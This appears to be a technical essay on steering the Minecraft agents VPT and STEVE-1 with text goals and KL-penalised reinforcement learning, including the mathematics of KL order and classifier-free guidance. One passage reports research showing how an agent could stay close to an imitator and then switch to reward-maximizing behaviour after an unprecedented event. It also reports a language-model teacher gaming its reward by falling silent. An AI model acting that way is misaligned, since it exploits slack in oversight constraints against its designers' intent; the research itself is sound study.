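# Steering game-pretrained agents with instructions and reinforcement learning: what remains of the gameplay they first learned

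## How a game-playing policy is pretrained, and what it means to override or redirect it

Behaviour cloning trains an agent by imitation. A neural network receives what a demonstrator saw and learns to predict what the demonstrator did next. The resulting policy maps everything the agent has observed so far to a probability for each action it could take now. With enough recorded video-game play to copy, such a policy plays passably without any rewards or instructions. Developers then steer it towards tasks by giving it a text goal as an extra input or by training it further on rewards. The agent's gameplay prior is its distribution of behaviour before any steering. The question is whether steering overrides that prior or only redirects it.

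The best documented case is VPT, a policy for the game Minecraft that Baker, Akkaya and colleagues described in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). OpenAI released its weights and much of its data, so outsiders can examine it. STEVE-1, which Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues described in *STEVE-1* (2023), is a version of VPT that follows short text instructions. Both are old by the field's standards, but *CrafterDojo* (2025) still lists them among Minecraft's high-quality foundation models, and researchers still train policies to imitate gameplay. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026), Yue, Salia and colleagues trained a policy for a variety of 3D games on more than 8,300 hours of human play. *NitroGen*, a policy for many games, was trained on internet videos in which an on-screen display shows the player's gamepad.

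### Survival mode and the order of tools

Minecraft is a 3D world of blocks that the player can dig up, carry and put down elsewhere. In survival mode, the player starts with nothing and has to gather or craft every item while monitoring health and hunger bars and fending off the zombies that appear at night.

Each tier of tools lets the player mine the material for the next. Hitting a tree for about three seconds yields a log. Logs make planks, and planks make sticks and a crafting table, where the player can make a wooden pickaxe. A wooden pickaxe can mine cobblestone, which makes stone tools and a furnace. With a stone pickaxe the player mines iron ore, smelts it in the furnace and makes an iron pickaxe, which can mine the diamonds for a diamond pickaxe. When Baker and colleagues timed proficient players, the median was 50 seconds for a crafting table, 1.2 minutes for wooden tools and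 2.3 minutes for stone tools. More than half the time, a diamond pickaxe took over 20 minutes. Since nearly all players make the tools in this order, a policy trained to imitate them can learn the order as a habit.

VPT plays as people do, with a mouse and keyboard. Twenty times a second it receives the screen, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, and picks a combination of keypresses and mouse movement. Simple tasks therefore take many actions. An agent already facing a tree must choose the attack action 60 times in a row to get a single log. An agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never gets one, so a reward for logs gives it almost nothing to learn from.

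### From web video to a policy

Web videos of Minecraft are plentiful, but they show only the screen, not which keys the player pressed. OpenAI got round this by making a much smaller set of recordings, paying contractors $20 an hour to play while it logged their screens, keypresses and mouse movements. It first asked them to play survival mode as they normally would, and later added some sessions of tree-chopping. Baker and colleagues used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action at each frame from a stretch of video. On contractor play held out from training, the network got 90.6% of keypresses right and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movement.

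That task is easier than cloning because the network sees the frames after an action as well as those before it. If the view swings left from one frame to the next, the player moved the mouse left, whatever their goal was. Cloning predicts actions from past frames alone, which, as OpenAI explained when it announced the model, requires inferring what the person wants to do and how to accomplish it.

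The team then searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and discarded videos whose titles or descriptions suggested console play, multiplayer games or similar content. This left about 270,000 hours. A classifier trained on 8,800 hand-labelled images then removed segments that showed logos or webcam pictures or came from game modes other than survival, leaving about 70,000 hours. Many of the search phrases ask for beginners' guides or the first episode of a series, so VPT's prior probably reflects what people do in a new world much more than what they do late in the game.

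Next the inverse dynamics model labelled every frame of those 70,000 hours with an action, and Baker and colleagues trained the policy on the labels. For a video with frames o₁ to o_T and inferred actions a₁ to a_T, training looks for the network weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σₜ −log π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Here π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) is the probability the policy assigns to the player's action at step t, given only the frames up to that step. The sum is small when the policy assigns high probability to the players' actions throughout. The largest model, called the VPT foundation model, has half a billion parameters and was trained for 30 passes through the data, which took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. Because of the cost, the team trained each version only once, so small differences between versions should carry little weight.

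People press nothing in about 35% of frames, while they wait for something or step away, but early models trained to imitate them often idled more than 95% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore removed the idle frames from the training data. Some of the finished model's restlessness probably comes from this filtering rather than from the players.

### What the untuned policy does

Left alone in a new survival world, the foundation model is active but rather aimless. Baker and colleagues ran it for 2,500 one-hour episodes. It chops trees, makes some planks and sticks, swims, kills zombies, hunts animals, eats berries and mushrooms, makes dyes from flowers, and takes items from village chests. It has also learned the players' technique of climbing by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underfoot. From the gameplay they inspected, Lifshitz and colleagues describe its default behavior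 as running around and exploring.

Its progress through the tools is poor by comparison. It makes 0.19 crafting tables an hour, or about one every five hours, while the contractors make 5.44 an hour, and it gets no further than the table. The contractors' figure may slightly overstate how often people usually make tables. According to OpenAI's code repository, *Video-Pre-Training* (2022), the company at one stage asked that at least half of the recorded play come from the first 30 minutes of a game, and players need a new table in each new world. Even so, a nearly thirtyfold gap needs explaining.

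Part of the explanation probably lies in what the policy imitates. The videos contain players who want a house, players who want diamonds and players who want to see what is over the hill, and nothing in the training data marks which is which. An idealised way to write this down is to give each player an aim g and call everything on the screen so far the history h. Then the behaviour that cloning copies is

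π(a | h) = Σ_g p(g | h) · π(a | h, g)

where p(g | h) is the share of players with aim g among those whose history looks like h, and π(a | h, g) is what players with that aim do next. The policy learns the left-hand side. Nothing obliges the network to keep the aims apart internally, and it has no input through which anyone could choose one; Baker and colleagues state plainly that "we cannot ask the model to perform specific tasks". A crafting table takes about 970 actions in pursuit of one end, and a policy that samples afresh from this mixture twenty times a second has a great many chances to drift to another.

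Baker and colleagues suggest a different cause, which may well operate alongside the drift. When they compared three sizes of model without fine-tuning, the smallest, with 71 million parameters, crafted the most and even made some wooden tools. After further training to imitate contractors building houses, the ranking reversed and the largest did best. They guess that large models come to rely on the look of web videos, which differs slightly from that of the test environment, and that a little further training on play from that environment corrects this.

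In either case, the untuned policy learned more from cloning than its behaviour shows. The foundation model stopped improving in free play about a third of the way through its training, but later snapshots continued to make better starting points for further cloning. It never smelts iron when left alone, though it trained on videos of players at furnaces and may have some latent ability to do so. A gameplay prior therefore includes behaviours with a very low probability, and a behaviour that seems new in a steered agent may already have been in the prior.

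### The released models and the two ways of steering them

OpenAI released several versions of VPT, called checkpoints, in up to three sizes labeled 1x, 2x and 3x by the width of the network's layers. The 2x model has 248 million parameters.

| Checkpoint | Training after the 70,000 hours | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | None | 1x, 2x, 3x |
| Early-game | More cloning, on about 3,000 hours of web video from the first minutes of new worlds | 2x, 3x |
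| House-building | More cloning, on about 420 hours of contractors building a simple house against the clock | 3x |
| Tuned by reinforcement learning | Rewards for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe, starting from the foundation, house-building or early-game model | 2x for each |

Further cloning already changes behaviour a good deal. The early-game model makes 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model, though Baker and colleagues saw only a refinement of existing behaviours in it. The house-building model makes 213 times as many as the foundation model and also makes stone tools. If that factor applies to the 0.19 tables an hour reported for the foundation model, the house-building model makes about 40 an hour, which is seven times the contractors' rate and far more than building a house requires.

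Lifshitz and colleagues steer with text by translating the instruction into a goal embedding, a numerical representation of a short clip showing the desired outcome, and feeding it to a VPT model that they have fine-tuned to accept such goals. At run time, they amplify the goal's effect on the action probabilities, a technique known as classifier-free guidance. Baker and colleagues use reward instead, training the policy to collect the items on the list. They keep it close to the frozen pretrained policy with a KL penalty, a loss that grows as the two policies' action probabilities diverge.

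The choice of checkpoint to represent "the prior" matters. Lifshitz and colleagues compare STEVE-1 with the early-game model, which collects more than the foundation model does. Of the starting points they tried for STEVE-1 itself, the best was a checkpoint already tuned with reinforcement learning. A habit in an agent built from that checkpoint could come from the web videos or from the training to obtain diamond pickaxes. OpenAI calls its cloned models more general than the reward-tuned ones, which suggests that reward tuning made the policy less general, but it gives no measurement to support this.

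### Redirected, overridden or forgotten

Steering redirects a habit when it selects among behaviours the prior already contains, and the old default returns when the steering signal is weak or absent. In the idealised formula above, redirecting changes the weights p(g | h) but not the behaviours themselves. Steering overrides a habit when the policy follows the steering signal where it conflicts with the prior, including in situations the policy did not train on. A habit can also disappear even though neither the instruction nor the reward required it to, because training on something else eroded it, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

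Task success rates do not distinguish these outcomes. Three agents could be tuned from the same policy, which digs up dirt in 10% of episodes and spends the rest wandering and chopping trees, until each gets dirt in 90% of episodes when told to. The first goes back to chopping trees as soon as the instruction is removed. The second ignores trees while the instruction lasts, even in landscapes it never trained in, but can still chop wood when asked. The third also ignores trees, but when asked for wood it punches the air because it no longer knows how to chop. The differences appear only when an experimenter removes the goal, sets one that conflicts with the habit, or puts the agent in an unfamiliar setting.

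| | Goal removed | Goal and habit conflict | Unfamiliar situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected | The old default returns | The habit wins when the goal signal is weak or when players almost never do what the goal asks | The agent falls back on what players usually do in similar places |
| Overridden | The habit may return if the goal was an input; it stays suppressed if training changed the default itself | The goal wins, even where the prior makes the required action very unlikely | The goal still wins |
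| Forgotten | The habit does not return | The goal meets no resistance, since the habit has gone | The agent fails where the old habit would have helped |

An agent's success at a task is the weakest evidence of steering when the instruction matches what the agent already tends to do. Lifshitz and colleagues suspect that travelling far is easy for STEVE-1 because it is close to what VPT does anyway, so a long walk after an instruction to explore doesn't show that the instruction had any effect. Instructions that conflict with a habit are a better test. In an early experiment with text goals, Baker and colleagues gave a VPT model the materials for a stone pickaxe and asked it for a wooden one, which is the weaker tool. The model often made the stone one anyway, as most players with those materials would. In those cases, steering had at most redirected the habit, not overridden it.

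A conflict test alone may not distinguish overriding from forgetting, because the agent follows the goal in both cases. Making the missing behaviour the goal separates the two. An agent whose tree-chopping habit has been overridden can still chop a tree when told to, whereas one that has forgotten how must learn it again. Skills that the policy never showed before steering, such as smelting iron, are harder to judge. If such a skill doesn't appear afterwards, the policy may have lost it or may never have had it in usable form.

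An agent can fail in more than one way in unfamiliar surroundings. When Lifshitz and colleagues gave STEVE-1 a clip of someone punching a cow as its goal, it sometimes ran to the nearest animal of any kind and punched it. They relate this to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues something close to the intended goal. Such an agent has neither followed its instruction nor returned to its default behaviour, so a failure counts as a return to pretrained behaviour only if the untuned policy would have done the same thing in the same place.

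Taking the goal away also means different things for the two kinds of steering. STEVE-1 can run without a goal because its developers left the goal out 10% of the time during fine-tuning. Its behavior without a goal may differ from VPT's original default, because fine-tuning also trained it to play that way on contractors' play and recordings of VPT models. The fair comparison is therefore with the checkpoint it started from. A reward-tuned policy has no goal input to remove, and withdrawing the reward after training does not change its action probabilities. The nearest equivalent is to observe the agent after it has collected everything it can be rewarded for, or when nothing that would still earn a reward is within reach.

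The three labels apply to individual habits, so different labels can fit the same agent. An agent may go back to exploring whenever its instruction lapses, make a weaker tool when asked even though this goes against everything it saw players do, and have lost the ability to climb on its own blocks.

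## What the mathematics of guidance and KL penalties allows

How far steering can change a habit depends partly on the formula used. The KL penalty and classifier-free guidance can both be solved by hand for a single decision. The solutions show which habits each method could remove and which it would leave unchanged, though training may not reach those solutions.

### The penalty in VPT's reward training

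The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two policies p and q that choose among the same actions, it is

KL(p, q) = Σₐ p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a))

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Because the sum weights each action by its probability under p, the first policy, swapping the policies changes the result. Suppose that players facing a tree attack it 99% of the time and walk away 1% of the time, while a trained policy does each half the time. The divergence is 0.64 nats with the players' policy first and 1.61 nats with the trained policy first.

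When they tune VPT on rewards, Baker and colleagues add this loss:

L = ρ · KL(π_pt, π_θ)

Here π_pt is the frozen pretrained policy, π_θ is the policy being trained, and ρ is the penalty weight. The formula puts π_pt first, while the sentence beneath it mentions π_θ first. The formula is better evidence of what the team did, because describing a divergence as "between" two policies doesn't specify their order. Only the training code could rule out a notation error.

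The penalty replaced the entropy bonus, a term that many reinforcement learning methods include to keep an agent's choices random so that it may find rewards it doesn't yet know about. Since random keypresses almost never earn even a log, Baker and colleagues assumed that players' habits would lead to new rewards far more often. With their penalty, an agent that sees no difference in value between its actions imitates players instead of acting at random. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that an entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty whose reference policy picks actions uniformly at random.

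VPT's penalty is an auxiliary loss, separate from the reward. Rudner and colleagues instead subtract their penalty from the reward at every step, so their agent also learns to avoid situations where it would later have to depart from the demonstrators' behaviour. VPT's loss gives the agent no such incentive, because it only pulls the agent's action probabilities towards the players' at each frame, in whatever situation the agent has reached while seeking reward.

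### What each order preserves

Consider one decision, and let Q(a) be the total future reward the agent expects after action a. With the pretrained policy first, the best policy maximises

Σₐ π(a)·Q(a) − ρ · Σₐ π_pt(a) · log(π_pt(a) / π(a))

while its probabilities sum to 1. Adding a multiplier c for that constraint and setting the derivative for each π(a) to zero gives

Q(a) + ρ·π_pt(a)/π(a) = c, and therefore π(a) = ρ·π_pt(a) / (c − Q(a))

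where c takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to 1. The left-hand equation is easier to interpret. Each action has its value plus a bonus, which grows as the agent uses the action less than players do, and at the optimum these totals are equal. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) derives this solution in an analysis of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, and *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) still builds on it.

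Under this order, every action that players sometimes take keeps some probability. An action that players never take can also receive probability, since it adds nothing to the sum in the penalty. If its value is far enough above the alternatives, c equals that value, and the action receives all the probability left over from the actions players do take.

With the trained policy first, the same procedure gives

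π(a) = π_pt(a) · exp(Q(a)/ρ) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1. An action with zero prior probability now stays at zero, however much it is worth. Existing habits have no such protection, because the exponential can shrink them to almost nothing.

The two penalties can differ greatly even for a small change. If an agent moves 10% of its probability from an action that players always take to one they never take, the pretrained-first penalty is 0.11 nats, while the trained-first penalty is infinite. In practice, a network like VPT's gives every action at least a tiny probability, so the trained-first penalty is large but finite.

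### A habit with a 99% share

Suppose the pretrained policy follows a habit with probability 0.99 and takes an alternative with probability 0.01, and the alternative has an advantage of 1 over the habit. With VPT's starting weight of ρ = 0.2, the policy still follows the habit about 20% of the time at the pretrained-first optimum and 40% at the trained-first optimum. The table adds a smaller penalty weight, a smaller advantage and a much rarer alternative.

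| Prior probability of the alternative | Its advantage | ρ | Habit's share, pretrained policy first | Habit's share, trained policy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 40% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.027 | 2.7% | almost nothing |
| 1% | 1/8 | 0.2 | 97% | 98% |
| 1% | 1/8 | 0.027 | 21% | 49% |
| One in a million | 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 99.99% |
| One in a million | 1 | 0.027 | 2.7% | almost nothing |

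For scale, VPT's reward function gives 1 for a crafting table and 1/8 for a log. The numbers illustrate the form of the two solutions and are not estimates of VPT's own probabilities. The agent can correct a bad keypress a twentieth of a second later, so the advantage weighed against the penalty at any one frame is usually much smaller than the reward for the item. This favours the habit. Baker and colleagues also rescale the targets from which the agent learns to estimate value, so a reward of 1 may not count as 1 against ρ.

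When the pretrained policy comes first in the KL penalty, the habit's share is roughly ρ divided by the advantage, whether players take the alternative once in a hundred times or once in a million. Rarity matters much more when the trained policy comes first, because the alternative then becomes the likelier choice only once ρ falls below the advantage divided by the logarithm of the prior odds against the alternative. That threshold is 0.22 for the 1% alternative and 0.07 for the one-in-a-million alternative.

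The order used in VPT's formula therefore lets reward training override the prior in principle, even where players almost never do what the reward requires. But the agent must first discover that the rare action is rewarded, and it learns an action's value only by trying it. The training run covered about 16.8 billion frames. A keypress with a one-in-a-million probability at every frame would occur some 17,000 times in that run, but a specific sequence of three such keypresses would almost certainly never occur. Minecraft requires long sequences of actions, so the prior can limit what reward training discovers even where the optimum is nearly independent of the prior.

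### How far the decay had gone

Baker and colleagues found that a high penalty weight kept the agent from optimising the reward properly and that a low one failed to protect its skills. Without any penalty, the agent never got beyond crafting tables. As a compromise, they started the weight ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after every iteration. They describe this as protecting skills early on while "guaranteeing that the policy can eventually maximize the reward function", however different from the pretrained policy it has to become.

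This is correct in the limit for any habit that lowers reward, since both solutions drive the habit's share to zero as ρ goes to zero. But the run lasted only roughly 4,000 iterations, so the penalty's weight ended at 0.2 × 0.9995⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.027, more than an eighth of its original value. In the worked example, the habit still accounts for 2.7% of choices at that weight. At twenty choices a second, the agent would follow the habit about once every two seconds. Reducing the habit to 0.2% of choices would take about 9,200 iterations, more than twice the length of the run.

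A vanishing penalty removes one obstacle to maximising the reward, but it doesn't help an agent that has never come across the next reward. It may even hurt, because the penalty protects skills that have not yet led to reward, and it weakens on a fixed schedule whether or not the agent has reached the stage where it needs them.

Habits that don't affect reward, by contrast, remain optimal throughout the decay. In both solutions, for any ρ above zero, two actions of equal value keep the proportions that players gave them. If it makes no difference to the reward whether the agent jumps as it runs or which of two trees it chops, the optimal policy is to do as players do, even at the end of the schedule. The pull towards that optimum weakens as ρ falls, so noise in training could still erode such habits. Even so, this kind of training should leave some prior behaviour that doesn't reduce reward,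 and finding it in a finished agent is not evidence that the reward training failed.

Training presumably computes the loss on frames from the agent's own episodes, as is usual for this family of algorithms, so the penalty holds the agent to the players' behaviour only in situations it visits. If the agent has not yet built a furnace, the penalty does not directly protect what it learned about furnaces. Any protection is indirect, because the same network weights produce its behaviour at furnaces and everywhere else.

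### Recent work on the order of the divergence

Recent work on the two orders is mostly about language models, where the pretrained-first version is called forward KL and the trained-first version reverse KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives an optimum for each, and the table shows that the two are not interchangeable.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* is about language models that reinforcement learning reduces to a single strategy for solving problems. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) arrives at the same pretrained-first optimum as the work on AlphaZero and proves a limit on how much it preserves. All strategies other than the best one together keep at most

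ρ · (1 − prior share of the best strategy) / (its advantage over the next best)

In the worked example the bound is 0.2 × 0.99 / 1, or 19.8%, almost exactly the share the habit keeps. The paper counts this as a failure of the penalty, since its aim is to preserve several strategies. Someone who wants a game-playing agent to abandon a bad habit would find the same bound reassuring.

In training comparisons, putting the trained policy first in the KL penalty tends to give higher scores. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that this order worked better for a small language model learning mathematical reasoning, and suggests that the other order keeps the model's choices too random. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports steadier learning but a lower final score with the fixed policy first. However, it measures distance from the policy that generated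 the latest batch of data rather than from the pretrained model, so the result is only loosely relevant to VPT. Neither experiment tests whether a skill that earns nothing now will still be there later, which is what Baker and colleagues needed to know. A penalty that keeps choices varied may hinder mathematical reasoning but still help in a game whose best rewards are thousands of actions away.

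*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, argues that reverse KL can preserve more than forward KL in a different use of the divergence, where it measures the distance to the behaviour that training is aiming at. Supervised training, which includes behaviour cloning, minimises the forward version. This makes the policy cover the new examples and can take probability away from old skills. Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse version and can shift the policy towards the new behaviour while leaving the old skills intact. If this also holds in games, the cloning that turned VPT into STEVE-1 could have caused more forgetting than the reward tuning did, although STEVE-1's training data included a good deal of ordinary VPT play.

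### Reward as evidence

The trained-first solution has the shape of Bayes' rule, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this is the right way to understand it. Call the solution π*. Substituting it into the objective gives

Σₐ π(a)·Q(a) − ρ·KL(π, π_pt) = ρ·log Z − ρ·KL(π, π*)

Since Z does not depend on π, maximising the left-hand side is the same as bringing π as close as possible to π*. In Bayesian terms, the pretrained policy is the prior, exp(Q/ρ) is the strength of the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. In the worked example, the prior odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the habit. At ρ = 0.2, the reward supplies evidence of exp(5), or 148 to 1, for the alternative. The resulting odds are about 1.5 to 1 against it, which gives the habit its 40% probability.

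Korbak and colleagues apply this to whole texts, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for the trajectories of an agent. A stretch of Minecraft play can take the place of a text. If the pretrained policy is a mixture of players with different aims, the update raises the weight of each aim according to how much reward its players tend to collect, and within each aim it favours the luckier or more skilful runs. It adds nothing that no player would have done. This is redirection in the strict sense, though with a small enough ρ it can look like a wholly new agent. (For trajectories the match is exact only if all the randomness is in the agent's choices. No policy can make Minecraft generate a more convenient world.)

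Letting the penalty vanish is less attractive. Korbak and colleagues show that without any penalty, the optimum is to produce the single best-rewarded output every time. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) finds the same collapse in image generators when the trained-first penalty approaches zero, with the model producing only the best output the reference model could have produced. It also notes that this penalty acts only on samples the trained model still generates, so it does not correct the agent for habits it has dropped. The pretrained-first penalty, by contrast, averages over what players would do and therefore still penalizes the loss of a habit. That makes it the more natural choice for Baker and colleagues, who said they were worried about forgetting, and is some further reason to take their formula at face value.

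The Bayesian reading is limited even where it applies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that it describes where training would end up after converging, and in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not explain a regularity in how reward grows with that distance, and that it gives little help in choosing settings such as the penalty weight. For VPT, the larger problem is that the equivalence holds only when the trained policy comes first in the KL divergence. Baker and colleagues print the opposite order, for which the optimum is not a Bayesian update of the players' behaviour, and training could add behaviour that was not there before.

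### When the cloned policy is a bad guide

A penalty can only be as sensible as the policy it refers to. Rudner and colleagues studied simulated robots that learn from a few expert demonstrations and then from reward, with a trained-first penalty. Their reference policies choose continuous movements from a bell curve with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². Away from the demonstrations, where the cloned network should be unsure, its variance shrank almost to zero. The divergence contains the term

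(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

where μ is the trained policy's mean, so a confident and wrong reference policy produces an enormous penalty for doing anything else. The gradients explode along with it.

To isolate the cause, one experiment fixed the reference policy's average movements at a level that earns 60% of the best possible return and varied only its confidence. The more confident the policy was, the less stable the training and the lower the return. On a task in which a robot hand opens a door, agents trained with the usual ways of estimating the policy's variance succeeded at most 20% of the time and then got worse. When the average movements stayed the same but the variance grew away from the demonstrations, success came close to 100%. Setting a minimum variance didn't solve the problem.

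VPT chooses among discrete actions, learned from 70,000 hours of video rather than 25 demonstrations, and puts the pretrained policy first in its KL penalty. An overconfident prior therefore cannot make the loss very large by itself, because that happens only when the trained policy gives almost no probability to something that players do. The pull towards poor actions in unfamiliar places could still carry over to VPT. If its imitation of late-game play deep underground is both confident and poor, the penalty will pull the agent towards those poor actions until the reward outweighs it or ρ decays enough.

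In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise the opposite worry, that an imitator leaves too many actions possible in unfamiliar situations. An agent that stays close to an imitator of trusted people therefore need not stay close to the people. Suppose the people never take some action, but the imitator takes it with a small probability because it can't rule it out. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the people.

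The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the people it copies and gives simpler ones more weight. For each hypothesis, there is a second one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts reward-maximizing actions. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so the imitator must give the second some probability, which depends on how much extra code that hypothesis needs. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to maximizing reward, with only a one-off increase in KL divergence. The bound on this increase does not depend on how much data the imitator trained on. More data only makes simple unprecedented events rarer, and does so extremely slowly.

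Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral, which played a teacher and received reward when the simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. With a KL limit of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the trained teacher used much of it early on to switch to silence, after which staying silent added very little divergence. When another model compared transcripts, it preferred the untuned teacher 89% of the time. With a limit of 10 nats, it still preferred the untuned teacher 85% of the time, although Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations (the factor corresponding to 10 nats) would contain such a teacher. This is decent evidence that a small divergence can allow a large and unwelcome change. The experiment does not test the theorem itself, which relies on an idealised imitator, and Cohen and colleagues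 acknowledge that they did not verify the link between high reward and simplicity.

For game-playing agents, the divergence should be added up over a whole episode. VPT's ten-minute training episodes have 12,000 frames, so a barely noticeable 0.001 nats per frame comes to 12 nats, more than the smaller of the two KL budgets that led the teacher to behave strangely. The comparison is rough, because Cohen and colleagues put the trained policy first in the KL divergence, while VPT puts it second. VPT's order gives even weaker assurance against strange behaviour, since even an action the imitator would never take adds only a finite penalty.

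As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses assigns it, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. No one yet knows how to compute it at a practical scale. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that such a plan works only until you want the AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another thought that reward generalises further than behaviour, since one can reasonably reward a win at chess without being able to imagine playing the moves that led to it. The same tension arises in Minecraft, where Baker and colleagues wanted an agent that obtains diamond pickaxes more reliably than its pretrained policy ever would, and so needed a penalty that would eventually weaken.

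### How guidance amplifies an instruction

Classifier-free guidance leaves the network's weights alone and changes the action probabilities as the agent plays. Lifshitz and colleagues added it to STEVE-1 because the policy, even with a goal as input, often ignored the goal and followed its prior behaviour. At every frame they run the network twice, once with the goal and once without, and combine the logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities:

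guided logits = (1 + λ) · logits with the goal − λ · logits without it

where λ is the guidance strength. A logit is the logarithm of a probability, up to a constant that is the same for all actions. Taking exponentials therefore gives

π_guided(a) ∝ π(a | goal) · [π(a | goal) / π(a)]^λ

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to p(goal | a), the probability that someone who takes action a is pursuing the goal. Estimating that probability would normally require a separate classifier, but here it comes from the two runs of the same network, which is why the method is called classifier-free guidance.

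Suppose the policy without a goal makes a wooden pickaxe in 10% of cases and the instruction raises this to 20%. The odds go from 1 in 9 to 1 in 4, a factor of 2.25. With λ = 5, guidance multiplies the instructed odds by 2.25 five more times. This raises the odds to about 14 to 1, a probability of about 93%, without any further training.

If the instruction changes none of the action probabilities, the ratio is 1 and guidance has no effect at any strength. If the network responds wrongly to the instruction, so that the pickaxe's probability falls from 10% to 8%, guidance at λ = 5 lowers it further, to 2.5%. Guidance also exaggerates other behavior associated with the goal. If players who are after wood jump more than others, a strongly guided agent may jump a great deal, whether or not jumping helps it get wood.

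Rare actions remain difficult to elicit. With guidance at λ = 5, an instruction that doubles an action's probability from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000 raises it to only 0.06%, whereas the same doubling took the pickaxe from 10% to 93%. Making the rare action the likelier choice would require a λ of about 16, which would also strengthen every accidental association with the goal.

The formula is a special case of the trained-first solution above. If the reference is the policy without a goal, the reward is the logarithm of the ratio in brackets, and ρ is 1/(1 + λ), then the optimum is exactly the guided policy. At λ = 5, this corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.17, close to the 0.2 that VPT's reward training started with. Guidance can therefore greatly amplify small preferences, but it cannot give probability to an action that has none. It causes no forgetting because it changes no weights.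 When the goal input is removed, the agent returns to its default behavior at the next frame, except for any effect of its memory of recent frames. If STEVE-1 permanently lost any habits, it must have lost them during fine-tuning.

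## Experiments that steer the Minecraft policy with text goals

People who film themselves playing Minecraft often talk as they play, and sometimes say what they are about to do. Baker and colleagues used this commentary in an early attempt to steer VPT with text. Their agent followed some instructions and ignored others. STEVE-1 does much better, in large part because guidance strengthens the instructions' effect.

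### Captions as instructions

About 17,000 hours of VPT's web video came with closed captions. Baker and colleagues cut these videos into 30-second pieces and gave every frame in a piece the same text: the captions within it, plus the line before and the line after. A language model turned the text into 4,096 numbers. A small new network processed these, and the policy added the result to its representation of each frame. They then trained the 2x foundation model, with this addition, for four passes through the captioned video. The objective was still to predict the player's next action, but the policy could now use the text as well as the picture.

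The team steered the agent by giving it a sentence that a player might say, such as "I'm going to chop wood". They tried seven sentences, with 1,000 five-minute episodes for each. The agent travelled significantly farther when the sentence was about exploring or finding water. It collected more seeds, oak logs or dirt when the sentence was about collecting them, and it also collected more dirt when the sentence was about digging. The team compared the sentences on the same trained network, so the extra training alone cannot explain the differences.

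Other instructions failed to make the agent gather flowers or hunt animals. The team also watched videos of its play and was not convinced that "I'm going to make a house" brought it any closer to building one. They judged the steering too weak to be practically useful. The untuned foundation model sometimes hunts and picks flowers, so a missing skill doesn't fully explain these failures. Players do these things less often than they chop wood, so the network had fewer chances to connect them with words. The captions are also a loose guide to behaviour, because each text covers at least 600 frames and much of what people say in a video has little to do with their next keypress.

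### The pickaxe test

None of the successful instructions asked for anything unusual. Crafting allows a harder test, because the materials players hold largely determine what they make next. Baker and colleagues gave the agent a crafting window, various materials, and a sentence naming an item, such as "I'm going to craft a wooden axe". The sentence had no significant effect on what the agent crafted. The agent seemed to make whatever players would most probably make next with those materials. For example, it often made a stone pickaxe when asked for a wooden one.

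In this test, the agent followed a habit instead of an instruction, but the evidence is thin. The team describes the test in a few sentences and doesn't say how many trials it ran or what rate it means by "often".

The training data probably did little to teach the network anything else. A player who talks about making a wooden pickaxe usually has only wood, so the materials already predict the pickaxe and the words add no information. The words would improve the prediction only if players with enough stone for a stone pickaxe sometimes said they would make a wooden one and then did, which hardly anyone does.

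An instruction can influence the agent without changing what it usually does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of players who have the materials for both pickaxes make the stone one, and that players about to make a wooden pickaxe are three times as likely to mention one as players about to make a stone pickaxe. An instruction to make a wooden pickaxe would then lower the odds in favour of stone from 19 to 1 to about 6 to 1, and the agent would still make the stone pickaxe 86% of the time. Classifier-free guidance at λ = 5 would apply the factor of three five more times and reduce that to 2.5%. Baker and colleagues did not use guidance, so their test shows only that the agent's habit outweighed a weak signal, if there was any signal at all.

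### How STEVE-1 learns to follow a goal

Lifshitz and colleagues replaced the captions with goals that describe what happens on the screen. They used MineCLIP, an existing model trained on Minecraft web videos and their transcripts. MineCLIP converts text and 16-frame clips, each less than a second of play, into the same kind of embedding. Its training brings the embeddings of matching clips and text close together.

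To attach goals to recorded play, the team used a procedure it calls packed hindsight relabelling, which treats whatever the player did as what the player was trying to do:

1. Take 640 frames of recorded play and jump ahead from the start by a random number of frames, between 15 and 200.
2. Compute the MineCLIP embedding of the clip at that point and make it the goal for every frame since the start.
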